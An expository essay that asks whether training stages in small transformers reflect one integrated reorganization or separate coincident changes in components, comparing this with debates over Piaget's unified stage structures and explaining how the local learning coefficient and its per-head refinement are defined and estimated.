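# Do training stages reorganize a whole neural network, or many parts separately?

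## Training stages and the parts of a transformer

In research on neural networks, a *stage* is a period of training between two proposed boundaries. Researchers usually place these boundaries where a curve that describes the whole network, such as its error over time, bends or flattens. They then look for what the network learned during each stage, and often find something they can name.

The curve has a single value for the entire network at each moment, so a bend looks the same whether the parts reorganized as one, each changing because the others changed, or several parts happened to change separately in the same period. Blocking the change in one part should help distinguish the two cases. It should hold up the other changes if the stage is one reorganization, but not if the changes are separate.

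### Tokens, weights, layers and heads

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These predictions depend on the network's *weights*, which are adjustable numbers. Even a small model has millions of them. At each step of training, an algorithm compares the predictions with the tokens that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. The *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. It is high when the network gives the correct next token a low probability, and it falls as training goes on. Researchers save copies of all the weights during training. They can use these *checkpoints* later to measure things nobody thought of measuring during the run.

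Most language models are transformers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described them in a way that much later research has adopted. A table of weights called the embedding first turns each token into a list of numbers. That list enters the *residual stream*, a running sum that passes through the whole network. Each *layer* reads the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back for the next layer to read. At the end, another table, the unembedding, converts the sum into a score for every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it.

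An *attention head* is a smaller unit within a layer that moves information from one place in the text to another. For each token, the head computes how strongly to attend to each earlier token, then copies something from those tokens into the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. Each head works with only a small share of the stream's dimensions, so two heads can write to different parts of it and never interact. A head in a later layer, however, can read what an earlier head wrote and build on it. A transformer's design therefore allows parts to develop separately or to rely on one another as they develop. Heads, layers, the embedding and the small normalization modules that rescale the stream all count as *components*, because the weights of each can be singled out.

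The best-studied case of one head building on another is the *induction circuit*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate what it does with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ...", which the circuit continues with "sat". Two heads produce this result:

1. A *previous-token head*, in an earlier layer, copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "sat" now carries a mark that "cat" came before.
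2. An *induction head*, in a later layer, starts from the second "cat" and searches for a position with that mark. It finds "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

The same procedure works on random tokens, provided the sequence has occurred once already, so the heads don't rely on having memorized that "sat" follows "cat". The procedure needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

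Olsson and colleagues found the best-known bend in a training curve when they followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the loss curve has a bump between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. During that window, induction heads form and the models become much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. They measured this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a nat is a unit of loss). One-layer models show no bump, form no induction heads and acquire little in-context learning.

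### The local learning coefficient in words

A network may reorganize internally while its predictions improve smoothly, so the loss alone can miss much of what changes. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead drew their stage boundaries from the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near their current values.

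Training can be pictured as moving downhill through a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the loss. If the network stops at the bottom of a round bowl, a step in any direction raises the loss. If it stops in a long, level trough, it can move along the bottom without changing the loss, and only a step sideways raises it. If both were filled with water and then drained to half the depth, the pool in the bowl would shrink to half its area. The pool in the trough would lose less than a third of its area, because it would get narrower but not shorter. The LLC measures this rate of shrinking, so it is higher for the bowl.

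A steep bowl and a shallow one have the same LLC because their pools shrink by the same fraction. A high LLC means that the solution needs many weights to have particular values, so researchers use it as a measure of the solution's complexity. Roughly speaking, they estimate it by making small random changes to a checkpoint's weights and measuring how much the loss rises.

### Five stages in a small language model

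Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers, eight attention heads in each, and about 3 million parameters (weights). The model is attention-only, meaning it lacks the second kind of layer that ordinary transformers place between attention layers. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text. The learning rate was constant, so a planned change in step size could not have caused a bend in the curve. The model is small enough for researchers to examine every head. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues later did so in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), and described the heads' development as staggered.

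Hoogland and colleagues divided the training run into five stages. They estimated the LLC of the whole network at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve lightly and placed a boundary at each plateau, where the slope came close to zero. Both the LLC and the idea of using plateaus come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. In that theory, an idealized learner settles around one solution for a while and then shifts quickly to another, so a plateau may mark a settled state. Hoogland and colleagues treat this as an analogy, since ordinary training is not the idealized process.

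| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences, and the use of position in the text |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning appears |
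| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The last column shows the results of separate tests that Hoogland and colleagues ran to check whether the stages corresponded to real changes in the model. Near the end of LM1, the model's predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to the bigram statistics of the training text. To test whether the model used position, they set the weights that encode each token's position to zero. This made almost no difference to the loss before step 900 but increased it afterwards. The match between the plateaus and the test results is good evidence that the LLC curve reflects real changes during training.

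The curve doesn't show where in the network those events took place, because it covers all the weights at once. A plateau would look the same whether one head had finished changing or all sixteen had. The tests also show that the stage boundaries only loosely match changes in individual parts. The induction circuit is a single mechanism, but it forms during both LM3 and LM4. Its heads had begun to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream as early as LM2, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. LM2 also includes quite different changes, in the positional weights and in the prediction of common sequences.

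Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model for comparison. Like the two-layer model, it finished learning bigrams, began to use position and started to improve on common sequences at step 900, so these changes do not seem to need a second layer. But stage numbers depend partly on the shape of the LLC curve. The one-layer model's curve has an additional turn before step 900, so the same changes fall at its second stage boundary and at the two-layer model's first.

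Hoogland and colleagues do not claim to have found every interesting development. They expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough to be distinguishable between plateaus. LM5 seems the most likely place for a missed development, since it fills two thirds of the run and the loss falls almost as much in it as in LM4, so the model was still learning something. LM3 is odd because the loss and the LLC both fall, as if the model were getting better and simpler at the same time. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be involved, but they leave the question open.

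The division holds up when the training is repeated. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs that Hoogland and colleagues made from different random starting weights, though LM5 split further in three of them. Work on other models and other curves has found similar regularity. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) used a statistical model to assign each step of training to one of a few phases. Changing the order of the training text changed how long the models spent in each phase but not the phases themselves. *Logic Before Language* (2026) cites another scheme, by Li and colleagues, with warm-up, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking phases. Repetition makes it unlikely that a stage is an accident of one run, but it does not show that the stage is a unified event, because separate changes can recur just as reliably when the architecture and the data stay the same.

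### Integrated reorganization or coincident local changes

Two competing descriptions could fit a stage such as LM4. In an *integrated reorganization*, components change together because each change depends on the others. In *coincident local changes*, several components change in the same period, but each would have changed even if the others had not. This timing need not be due to chance, because the components share the same training text and the same loss, and either could cause separate changes at about the same time.

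Olsson and colleagues checked that the bump did not coincide with a scheduled change in the training settings, but they noted that the network might at that point be learning the more general skill of making one layer use the output of another. Induction heads and other mechanisms would then appear together as products of that skill, with none of them causing the rest.

The timing of the bend can also mislead. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), the unembedding changes mostly in the same early part of training to which researchers date many transitions, including the induction bump. A network can learn to represent something before it learns to express it in its output, so a bend in a curve of outputs may mark when the unembedding began to use what other components had already learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes more generally that an ability may appear suddenly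 although the mechanism behind it developed gradually. A bend also need not involve much of the network. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) cites several studies in which new specialized heads emerged in successive stages, often with a sharp change in loss, so a few heads may be enough to bend the curve.

A real stage may well be partly integrated and partly coincidental. The induction head in the cat example is useless without a previous-token head, so these two are good candidates for a real link. But the link may run in only one direction, because knowing the previous token also helps to predict common three-token sequences, and a previous-token head could develop for that reason alone. A third head in the same layer might be memorizing phrases, independently of both. If a stage contained all three, the first two might be linked while the third only developed at the same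 time, and the useful question would be how far the integration reaches. Psychologists faced the same difficulty in studying children, after Jean Piaget proposed that one unified structure underlies all the abilities of a stage.

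## What Piaget meant by a unified structure, and how it fared in tests

The Swiss psychologist Piaget (1896–1980) divided the development of children's thinking into stages, usually four. In the *sensorimotor* stage, infants know things by perceiving them and acting on them. In the *preoperational* stage, from about age two, children can think about absent things but make characteristic mistakes in reasoning. In the *concrete-operational* stage, which starts at six or seven, they begin to reason logically about objects they can see and handle. In the *formal-operational* stage, which starts at about eleven, they begin to reason about hypotheses.

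Piaget did not think of these stages as convenient cuts in a continuous process. He believed that the abilities of a stage belong together because one organization underlies them all, and he called this organization the *structure d'ensemble*, or structure of the whole. Most tests of the idea concern the concrete-operational stage, and especially three abilities:

- *Conservation* is the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. An experimenter lays out two even rows of chips and then spreads one of them. Preschool children usually answer that the longer row now has more chips.
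- *Classification* includes understanding that a class contains its subclasses. Shown six roses and four tulips, preschool children usually answer that there are more roses than flowers. Psychologists call this a class-inclusion task.
- *Seriation* is putting things in order, such as sticks from shortest to longest.

According to *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts* (Gelman and Baillargeon, 1983), nobody seriously doubts that preschool children fail the standard versions of these tasks. Researchers disagree about why they fail, and whether one change in children's thinking explains their later success on all of them.

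### One system of reversible operations

An *operation*, in Piaget's sense, is an action that a child can perform in thought and also undo in thought. Adding the roses (A) to the tulips (A′) gives the flowers (B), and taking the tulips away again leaves the roses:

A + A′ = B, and B − A′ = A.

A child who can mentally separate the flowers into roses and tulips and then recombine them can think about the roses as a part while keeping the whole in mind. Without the ability to recombine them, the child has only the tulips left to compare with the roses, and so answers "roses".

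Piaget found the same reversibility in the other abilities. The child can undo the spreading of the chips by imagining them pushed back together. In seriation, the child can read one relation in two directions, seeing that a stick in the middle of the row is longer than the one before it and shorter than the one after it. Piaget described these operations with algebraic systems that he called groupings. Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*, counts eight groupings for handling separate objects and eight corresponding ones for relations in space and time. The "single" structure of the stage is therefore a family of related systems, which leaves some room for argument about how closely the abilities should go together.

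Piaget also proposed specific links between abilities. He concluded that the concept of number combines classification with seriation, because to count five chips, a child has to treat them all as the same kind of thing and yet tell them apart by their place in the count. This claim is easier to test than the general one. If it is right, a child should not master number long before mastering classification and seriation.

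### Piaget's criteria for a stage

Piaget set out five conditions that a series of stages should meet. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, examined them one by one:

- *Invariant sequence*: the abilities of one stage appear before those of the next, in every culture, although the ages may differ.
- *Cognitive structure*: each stage has its own structure, which covers the abilities of that stage.
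- *Integration*: the structure of a new stage takes in the structure of the previous one as a part.
- *Consolidation*: each stage completes what the previous stage prepared, and prepares the next.
- *Equilibration*: each stage is a period of relative balance, more stable than the one before.

Only the structure criterion requires a stage to be unified. The sequence, integration and consolidation criteria lead to predictions about order, and Brainerd pointed out that an order can follow from the tasks themselves. For example, no child learns to multiply whole numbers before learning to add them, because multiplication is repeated addition, and this explains the order without a hidden reorganization.

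Brainerd took equilibration more seriously. If children acquired many abilities in a burst and then few for a while, that would be good reason to think the abilities had a common cause. The evidence he reviewed showed smooth, gradual growth instead. The plateaus that Hoogland and colleagues used to divide their training run come close to meeting this criterion, but even a clear burst would not show that a stage is unified. One of Brainerd's examples of a burst is the jump in language and arithmetic skills when children start school. School could help children learn both faster without either skill depending on the other.

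### Do the abilities appear together?

Critics drew two predictions from the structure criterion. If one structure produces all the abilities of a stage, those abilities should appear at about the same age, and a child who has one should tend to have the rest. Researchers usually tested the second prediction with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

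In a section titled "Are There Structures d'Ensemble?", Gelman and Baillargeon report that most studies of this kind failed to find high correlations. Hamel's 1974 study gave one of the more favorable results. Hamel worked out which abilities should go together if Piaget was right about number, then tested children on tasks including number conservation, matching objects one to one, seriation and class inclusion. The number tests correlated with each other at 0.50 to 0.80, and with multiple classification, in which a child sorts things by two properties at once, at 0.45 to 0.66. Class inclusion had no significant correlation with any of the other tasks. These results suggest that the other abilities do form a cluster, but that it excludes class inclusion, which Piaget considered essential to it.

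Other results were worse for Piaget, even within a single kind of ability. Tuddenham (1971) compared seriation with transitive inference (concluding that A is longer than C because A is longer than B and B is longer than C). Both abilities concern order, so they ought to share a structure if any two abilities do, but their correlation was 0.28 and not statistically significant. Dimitrovsky and Almy (1975) tested 408 children on seriation and on putting mixed-up objects back in order. About a third (134) passed the seriation task, but only a tenth (41) passed the reordering one.

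Low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, however, because chance errors in testing and differences in difficulty both lower a correlation. If two abilities always went together, but chance accounted for 30% of the variation in scores on each test, the expected correlation would be 0.7 rather than 1. Chance alone could lower it to 0.28 only if it accounted for most of the variation. As for difficulty, if all 41 children who could reorder objects were also among the 134 who could seriate, the two abilities would be as closely linked as the pass rates allow, yet the correlation between passing one test and passing the other would be only about 0.48. A regular delay between two abilities can therefore look like a lack of connection.

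A high correlation can also mislead. In a commentary that accompanied Brainerd's article, Kurt Fischer cited a study in which he and two colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between classification skills and shoe size in children aged two to seven. Any two things that grow with age will correlate in a group of mixed ages. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing children of the same age, or by following each child and recording when each ability appears.

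In 1979, Tomlinson-Keasey and colleagues compared when 38 children passed a class-inclusion task with when they could conserve amount. Thirteen passed class inclusion first, 12 conserved amount first, and 13 did both at the same time. Even allowing for some testing errors, this result is hard to reconcile with either ability strictly depending on the other, because many children acquired each one without the other. It also counts against a regular delay between the two. Kofsky had found similar variation within classification in 1966. Her tasks had a clear order of difficulty across the whole group, but only 27% of the children individually fitted that order.

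The age at which an ability appears also depends on the test. Koslowski sorted children into Piaget's three levels of seriation using the usual ten sticks, then tested them with four. Among those at the lowest level, who supposedly could not seriate at all, 75% could build an ordered row of four sticks and 81% could insert two more into such a row. If one ability is tested with ten items and another with four, they may seem to develop years apart mainly because the tasks differ.

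Some evidence favors a common organization. *The functional and developmental organization of cognitive developmental sequences* presents results from 629 adolescents aged 12 to 18. A statistical analysis separated their reasoning into five domains but also found a common factor, a source of variation shared by all five. But the adolescents' ages spanned six years, so, as in the shoe size example, growing older and spending longer at school could account for some of what the domains share.

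Abilities could also develop together because they share a limit, without forming a unified structure. John Flavell, an American psychologist, examined *concurrence*, the simultaneous development of a stage's abilities, in a 1971 paper on the properties of stages. It is useful to consider concurrence separately, because a new kind of thinking could appear in some abilities before others. Fischer cited Flavell's paper to support the conclusion that synchrony is rare. In 1982, however, Flavell suggested that a child's capacity for processing information may limit how uneven her thinking can become. As that capacity grew, many abilities could improve during the same period even if none of them depended on the others.

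### The same structure at different ages

Piaget knew that abilities with the same structure do not always appear together. In the standard example, an experimenter rolls one of two equal balls of clay into a sausage and asks whether the two pieces still have the same amount of clay, weigh the same, and would displace the same volume of water. The reasoning is the same each time, but children usually realize that the amount stays the same first, then the weight, then the volume. Piaget put the conservation of number at six or seven, of amount at about eight and of weight at about ten. He called such a delay within a stage a *horizontal décalage* (French for a gap or lag). A *vertical* décalage is the delay before a child rebuilds an old structure at a higher stage, as when a toddler who can find her way around a room later learns to represent the route in thought.

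As Winstanley explains, horizontal décalage is an anomaly for the stage theory. If one structure is enough for all three clay problems, the structure doesn't explain why a child solves them years apart. In 1968 Piaget attributed the delays to the "resistance of the objects", meaning that some material is harder to bring under a structure than other material. Winstanley finds this unsatisfactory because Piaget did not say how objects resist. The explanation is also too flexible, because it can account for any delay if the only sign that weight resists more than amount is that children master it later.

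Abilities from the same stage can develop at different speeds, and what children practice seems to be part of the reason. Winstanley describes a 1975 study in which Dasen compared Inuit and Aboriginal Australian children, who came from hunting and gathering communities, with Ebrié children in Ivory Coast, who came from a farming community that stored and exchanged food. The Inuit and Aboriginal children learned spatial concepts faster. The Ebrié children learned conservation faster, though the results for conservation were less clear-cut.

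Piaget's later work gave décalage a more positive role. In this account, ways of thinking develop fairly independently in different fields and at different speeds. They conflict when they meet, and resolving the conflict produces a new structure. This allows much more local change than a structure that arrives all at once. Integration comes at the end of a period of separate development, so a researcher who looked only at the early part would see separate abilities.

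By the early 1980s many researchers had given up the strong version of the theory. Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, concluded that development is usually uneven and that children do not change in all domains at once. They still saw evidence for weaker "levels", at which behavior reorganizes quickly in many domains but not all. They placed four of these between the ages of 4 and 18, and suggested recognizing a new level by a spurt on some continuous measure and a temporary drop in the stability of a child's behavior across tasks. The spurt resembles the bends that researchers look for in training curves. It could be useful to measure instability too, since a skill can grow quickly without disturbing anything else.

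### Does a stage explain anything?

Brainerd had a more basic objection, which would apply even if all the abilities had appeared together. He argued that a theory of stages explains behavior only if it names the causes of the change and gives a way to measure them independently of the behavior. Suppose a mother asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb, and a psychoanalyst answers that the boy is in the oral stage. Unless the psychoanalyst can identify the oral stage apart from behavior such as thumb-sucking, the answer only repeats that the boy sucks his thumb.

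Brainerd's example of a stage that passes this test comes from salamander embryos. At a certain stage the embryo bends when someone touches its skin, and researchers can identify that stage from events in the nervous system without touching the embryo. Piaget had no comparable measurement. By Brainerd's account, Piaget found a structure common to tasks that children solve at about the same age, then used that structure to explain why they solve them.

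Brainerd also showed that a structure of this kind may fit too many tasks. Piaget assigned one structure, a set of four transformations, to the formal-operational stage. In a system with two variables, each of which can take two values, the four transformations are:

1. leave everything as it is;
2. change the first variable;
3. change the second variable;
4. change both.

Doing any two of these in a row gives the same result as doing one of the four. Mathematicians call this system the Klein four-group. Piaget used it to explain why children cannot work out the motion of a snail on a moving board until adolescence. But the number conservation task, in which the experimenter can lengthen or shorten either of two rows of chips, has the same form, and children pass it years earlier. The algebra describes both problems correctly but does not show what goes on in a child who solves them.

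Two commentaries on Brainerd's article defended structural explanations. Fischer argued that a structure can explain development without identifying prior causes, as the periodic table does for facts in chemistry. But the structure must correctly predict new findings about the order in which abilities develop and which ones develop together. He thought Piaget's structures could have explained development, but many of their predictions were wrong. Flavell argued that Brainerd had confused explaining how a stage arises with using the stage to explain a child's behavior. A process in a child's mind can explain her answer to a conservation question even if nobody knows how she acquired that process.

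Flavell's distinction seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it doesn't remove the need for independent evidence.

 A researcher who infers the process from the child's answers and then uses it to explain those same answers is back where Brainerd started.

### What could count against a unified structure?

*In defense of Piaget's theory* (Lourenco and Machado, 1996) replied to ten common criticisms of Piaget. One was that abilities he predicted would appear together did not. The paper argued that the structure d'ensemble concerns the form of reasoning and does not require abilities to appear simultaneously. An eight-year-old may argue that the clay sausage contains as much clay as the ball because nobody added or removed any. If she uses the same argument about weight two years later, her reasoning has the same form despite the delay.

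This is a fair reading of much of what Piaget wrote. Gelman and Baillargeon, who reject his broad stages, had already granted that he never really claimed perfect synchrony and that he often described some abilities in a stage as precursors to others. But if the defense doesn't claim synchrony, some other observation must be able to prove it wrong. Otherwise "unified" means only that a psychologist can describe several abilities in the same terms.

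Osherson provided such an observation in 1974. He started from a set of axioms for concrete operations that Piaget had endorsed, derived theorems from them, and turned some of the theorems into two groups of tasks, one about lengths and the other about classes. The axioms implied which tasks a child should pass together. If one theorem follows from axiom 1, another from axiom 2, and a third from both axioms combined, then a child who passes the task for the third should also pass the tasks for the other two. Children did about equally well overall on lengths and on classes but made different patterns of errors, so the two abilities did not seem to share the organization that the axioms described.

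A defender can reply that the axioms were wrong and the true structure remains to be found, which Gelman and Baillargeon accept is possible. But no result could refute the claim that some structure exists, so the claim is testable only if its defender specifies the structure before looking at the data. A defender who attributes delays to the difficulty of the material likewise needs a measure of difficulty that is independent of the ages at which children succeed.

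Another way to test the defense is to change one ability and see whether the others change. Mounoud, in *Similarities Between Developmental Sequences at Different Age Periods*, proposed that a general capacity for dividing a whole into abstract parts comes into use at about age six and contributes to reading, understanding sentences and using simple tools. Learning to read an alphabet involves splitting words into single speech sounds. Children of about six and a half succeeded at this 17% of the time after three months of primary school and 37% after six months. Portuguese adults who had never learned to read did about as well as the children with three months of schooling. Growing up was evidently not enough to develop this skill, and teaching made a large difference.

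Mounoud allows for this by proposing that the capacity appears only when a task calls for it. To test whether the capacity is general, researchers would have to teach children to split words and see whether this also changes how they understand sentences or use tools. If those abilities stayed the same, there would be little reason to think one capacity underlies all three. Researchers can give children extra teaching, but they can hardly remove an ability that is already developing, and they cannot raise the same child twice to compare the results.

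### Three tests for a network

The research on children raises three separate questions about a training stage: whether components change at the same time (*synchrony*), whether one change needs another (*dependence*), and whether the components form a single system once they have changed (*common organization*).

| Test | Integrated reorganization predicts | Coincident local changes predict |
|---|---|---|
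| Synchrony | The changes fall close together for the length of the stage, or follow each other in a regular order. When one comes late in a repeated run, the others tend to come late too. | The changes may fall close together or far apart. One can come earlier or later without the others. |
| Dependence | Preventing the change in one component stops, delays or alters the change in others. | The other components change as they would have anyway. |
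| Common organization | A description of the components as one system predicts their behavior better than separate descriptions do. | Separate descriptions predict their behavior just as well. |

Synchrony is the easiest to measure and the least conclusive. Two components will often correlate over a training run because both change as training goes on. Comparing when they change across repeated runs is better, but a common cause that varies from run to run could still shift both changes together. A large gap between the changes does not show that the components are independent, because one may have to finish changing before the other can start.

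Dependence between changes is the most direct evidence of whether a stage is integrated, because an integrated reorganization is defined in terms of it. The order of events can rule out some forms of dependence. If one head regularly develops before another in some runs and after it in others, neither can strictly depend on the other. A fixed order proves much less, as Brainerd's example of addition and multiplication shows, so researchers have to intervene in training to test whether one change depends on another. They also need to test both directions, since an induction head may depend on a previous-token head that doesn't depend on it.

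A good way to test for common organization is Osherson's method of specifying the proposed system, working out what it predicts about the parts, and comparing those predictions with what the parts do. Brainerd's four-group shows that a shared pattern may describe the task rather than a common system. Two heads may follow the same pattern because the training text rewards it in both places, even if the heads are separate and neither uses the other.

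Networks differ from children in ways that mostly help the researcher. Psychologists have to infer a child's mental structure from answers to questions, while anyone with a checkpoint can read every weight in a network and measure what each attention head does. Researchers can also change one component and repeat the training from the same starting weights, with nothing else different. They therefore have both the independent measurements that Brainerd asked for and the controlled comparison that studies of children lack.

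But conservation and seriation are abilities to perform tasks, and an attention head is not their counterpart, because a network may need several heads for one task or use one head for many. Piaget also expected the abilities of a stage to share a form, whereas the parts of an integrated mechanism may do quite different jobs. An induction circuit, for example, works because its two heads behave differently. Similarity between heads is therefore a poor measure of integration. A test score for the whole network cannot show which head has changed, so each component needs its own measure.

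## Measuring change in a single component

The LLC gives one number for a whole network. To get a number for each attention head, Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to one part of the weights at a time and called the result the *refined* LLC. Because of how the LLC is defined, a head's refined LLC depends on the rest of the network as well as on the head itself, which matters when two heads seem to change together.

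### Volume near a minimum

Suppose training has reached a local minimum, a setting of the weights w₀ with no lower loss anywhere nearby. Choose a small tolerance t, and let V(t) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than t. In the picture of a landscape filled with water, t is the depth of the water and V(t) is the size of the pool. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC, written λ, by how this volume shrinks as t approaches zero:

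V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (log 1/t)^(m − 1)

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. This leads to an equivalent definition:

λ = the limit of −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)] as t approaches 0

In other words, λ is the number of extra bits of information it takes to halve an error that is already small.

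For a single weight w with loss w², the settings within tolerance run from −√t to √t, a length of 2√t, so λ is 1/2. A loss of 100w² also gives 1/2 because steepness doesn't affect λ. A loss of w⁴ is flatter at the bottom and gives 1/4, and a weight with no effect on the loss gives 0. When the loss is quadratic in every direction, each weight contributes 1/2, and a network with d weights cannot have an LLC above d/2.

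### From volume to an estimate

Nobody can measure V(t) directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead draw random settings near w₀ and record how much the loss rises. The connection with volume comes from Bayesian statistics. Given n training examples, a Bayesian gives each setting a weight in proportion to exp(−nL), where L is its average loss. Settings with a loss much more than 1/n above the minimum then hardly count. The remaining ones fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is roughly n^(−λ), so the whole neighborhood has a total weight of about exp(−nL(w₀)) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this total is the *free energy*:

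free energy ≈ nL(w₀) + λ log n

The free energy is as hard to compute as the volume. But Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, showed that the average of nL over a suitably flattened distribution comes close to it. Subtracting nL(w₀) and dividing by log n then gives the estimator:

estimated λ = nβ × [average of L(w) − L(w₀)]

The average runs over settings w drawn with probability proportional to

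exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) |w − w₀|²)

The *inverse temperature* β controls how strongly the distribution favors low loss and equals 1/log n in Watanabe's result. The *localization strength* γ keeps the samples near the checkpoint.

The formula gives the right answer for a single weight with loss w² if γ is small enough to ignore. The samples then follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ), which is also their average loss. Multiplying this by nβ gives 1/2. With a loss of 100w², the samples stay ten times closer to the minimum, so the average loss and the estimate are the same.

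### One component and one kind of text

To refine the LLC by weights, divide the network's weights into those of one component, v, and all the rest, u. Hold u at its values in the checkpoint, u₀, and let V(t) be the volume of settings of v alone that keep the loss within tolerance:

L(u₀, v) < L(u₀, v₀) + t

The *weight-refined* LLC is the rate at which this smaller volume shrinks. It measures how tightly the loss constrains the component when the rest of the network is held fixed.

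The *data-refined* LLC uses the same checkpoint, with no further training, but replaces L with L′, the loss on a different collection of texts. It measures how tightly performance on those texts constrains the weights. Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher values on computer code than on general text, because code often repeats variable names, and this is what they found. They also replaced the texts' actual next tokens with the predictions of a trained one-layer transformer. The resulting LLC measures how tightly the weights are constrained by what a one-layer model can predict.

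The two refinements combine. The component's weights vary, the other weights stay fixed, and the condition uses the new loss:

L′(u₀, v) < L′(u₀, v₀) + t

With all the weights in v and the original training text in L′, this is the ordinary LLC again.

### The sampling procedure

Wang and colleagues drew their samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with random noise added at every step. They used a step size of 0.001, an inverse temperature of 30/n (so that nβ is 30), a localization strength of 200, and four runs, or chains, of 200 draws each. The procedure for one head at one checkpoint is as follows:

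1. Load the checkpoint and fix every weight outside the head.
2. Take a batch of texts and compute the loss and its gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Keep only the part of the gradient that belongs to the head.
3. Change the head's weights by −0.0005 × [30 × gradient + 200 × (v − v₀)], then add random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03 to each weight. The first term lowers the loss, the second pulls the weights back toward the checkpoint, and the noise spreads them out.
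4. Record the loss on the batch, and repeat from step 2 until the chain has 200 draws.
5. Run four such chains from the same checkpoint.
6. Average the 800 losses, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by 30.

If disturbing the head raises the loss by 0.1 nats on average, the head's refined LLC is 3. Repeating the procedure at many checkpoints gives a curve of its refined LLC over training.

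At these settings, a weight with no effect on the loss typically wanders about 0.07 from its starting value. Hoogland and colleagues, who used nearly the same procedure on the whole network, describe three ways that wrong settings cause problems. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate explodes. If the step size is too small, the chain ends before the average settles. If the localization is too weak, the chain moves to a better solution, and the estimate can drop below zero because the disturbed network performs better than the original. Settings that work at the end of training may also fail at earlier checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues reused the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint, which smoothed the curve without changing its overall shape.

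### Two weights, three losses

A network with only two weights, a and b, illustrates what refined values can miss. Each weight stands for one component. The calculation follows from the definition and does not come from any of the papers.

| Loss | Minimum | Refined LLC of a | Refined LLC of b | Sum of the parts | LLC of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | a = b = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
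| (ab − 1)² | a = b = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a²b² | a = b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

With the loss a² + b², the settings within a tolerance t form a disc of area πt, so the two weights together have an LLC of 1. Each weight alone has an LLC of 1/2. Wang and colleagues note that LLCs add whenever the loss is a sum of functions that share no weights.

The loss (ab − 1)² is zero when ab = 1. If b is fixed at 1, the loss for a is (a − 1)², which has a local learning coefficient (LLC) of 1/2. The same holds for b when a is fixed at 1. When both can vary, a change in one can compensate for a change in the other, so a = 2 and b = 1/2 also give zero loss. The settings with loss below a tolerance t form a narrow band along the curve ab = 1. As t shrinks, the band's width shrinks in proportion to √t but its length stays the same, so the LLC for a and b together is also only 1/2.

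When the loss is a²b² and both weights are 0, changing either weight alone leaves the loss at 0, so each appears to be completely free. But the loss rises if both change, so they are not free together. The area where the loss is within a tolerance t is proportional to √t · log(1/t), apart from smaller terms, so the LLC is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives a method for finding the exact LLC of any polynomial loss in two weights from a diagram of its exponents. As an independent check on the values for the whole, this method also gives 1, 1/2 and 1/2 for these three losses.

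If the sum of the parts differs from the whole, the components interact, but they can also interact when the two are equal. For example, with the loss a² + ab + b², the parts sum to the whole (1/2 + 1/2 = 1), even though the best value of a depends on b.

A more serious problem is that the refined LLC can mislead us about when a component changes. In the earlier example, (ab − 1)², we can hold a at 1 and move b from 0 to 1, as if b were a later component that gradually starts to use the output of a. When b is 0, the product is 0 whatever a is, so the refined LLC of a is 0. When b reaches 1, the refined LLC of a is 1/2, although a has not moved.

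Between those two ends, a = 1 is not the best value for a, so strictly speaking the definition does not apply. The loss a²b² does not have this problem, because a = 0 minimizes it for every b. At a = 0, the refined LLC of a is 0 when b is 0 and 1/2 for any other b.

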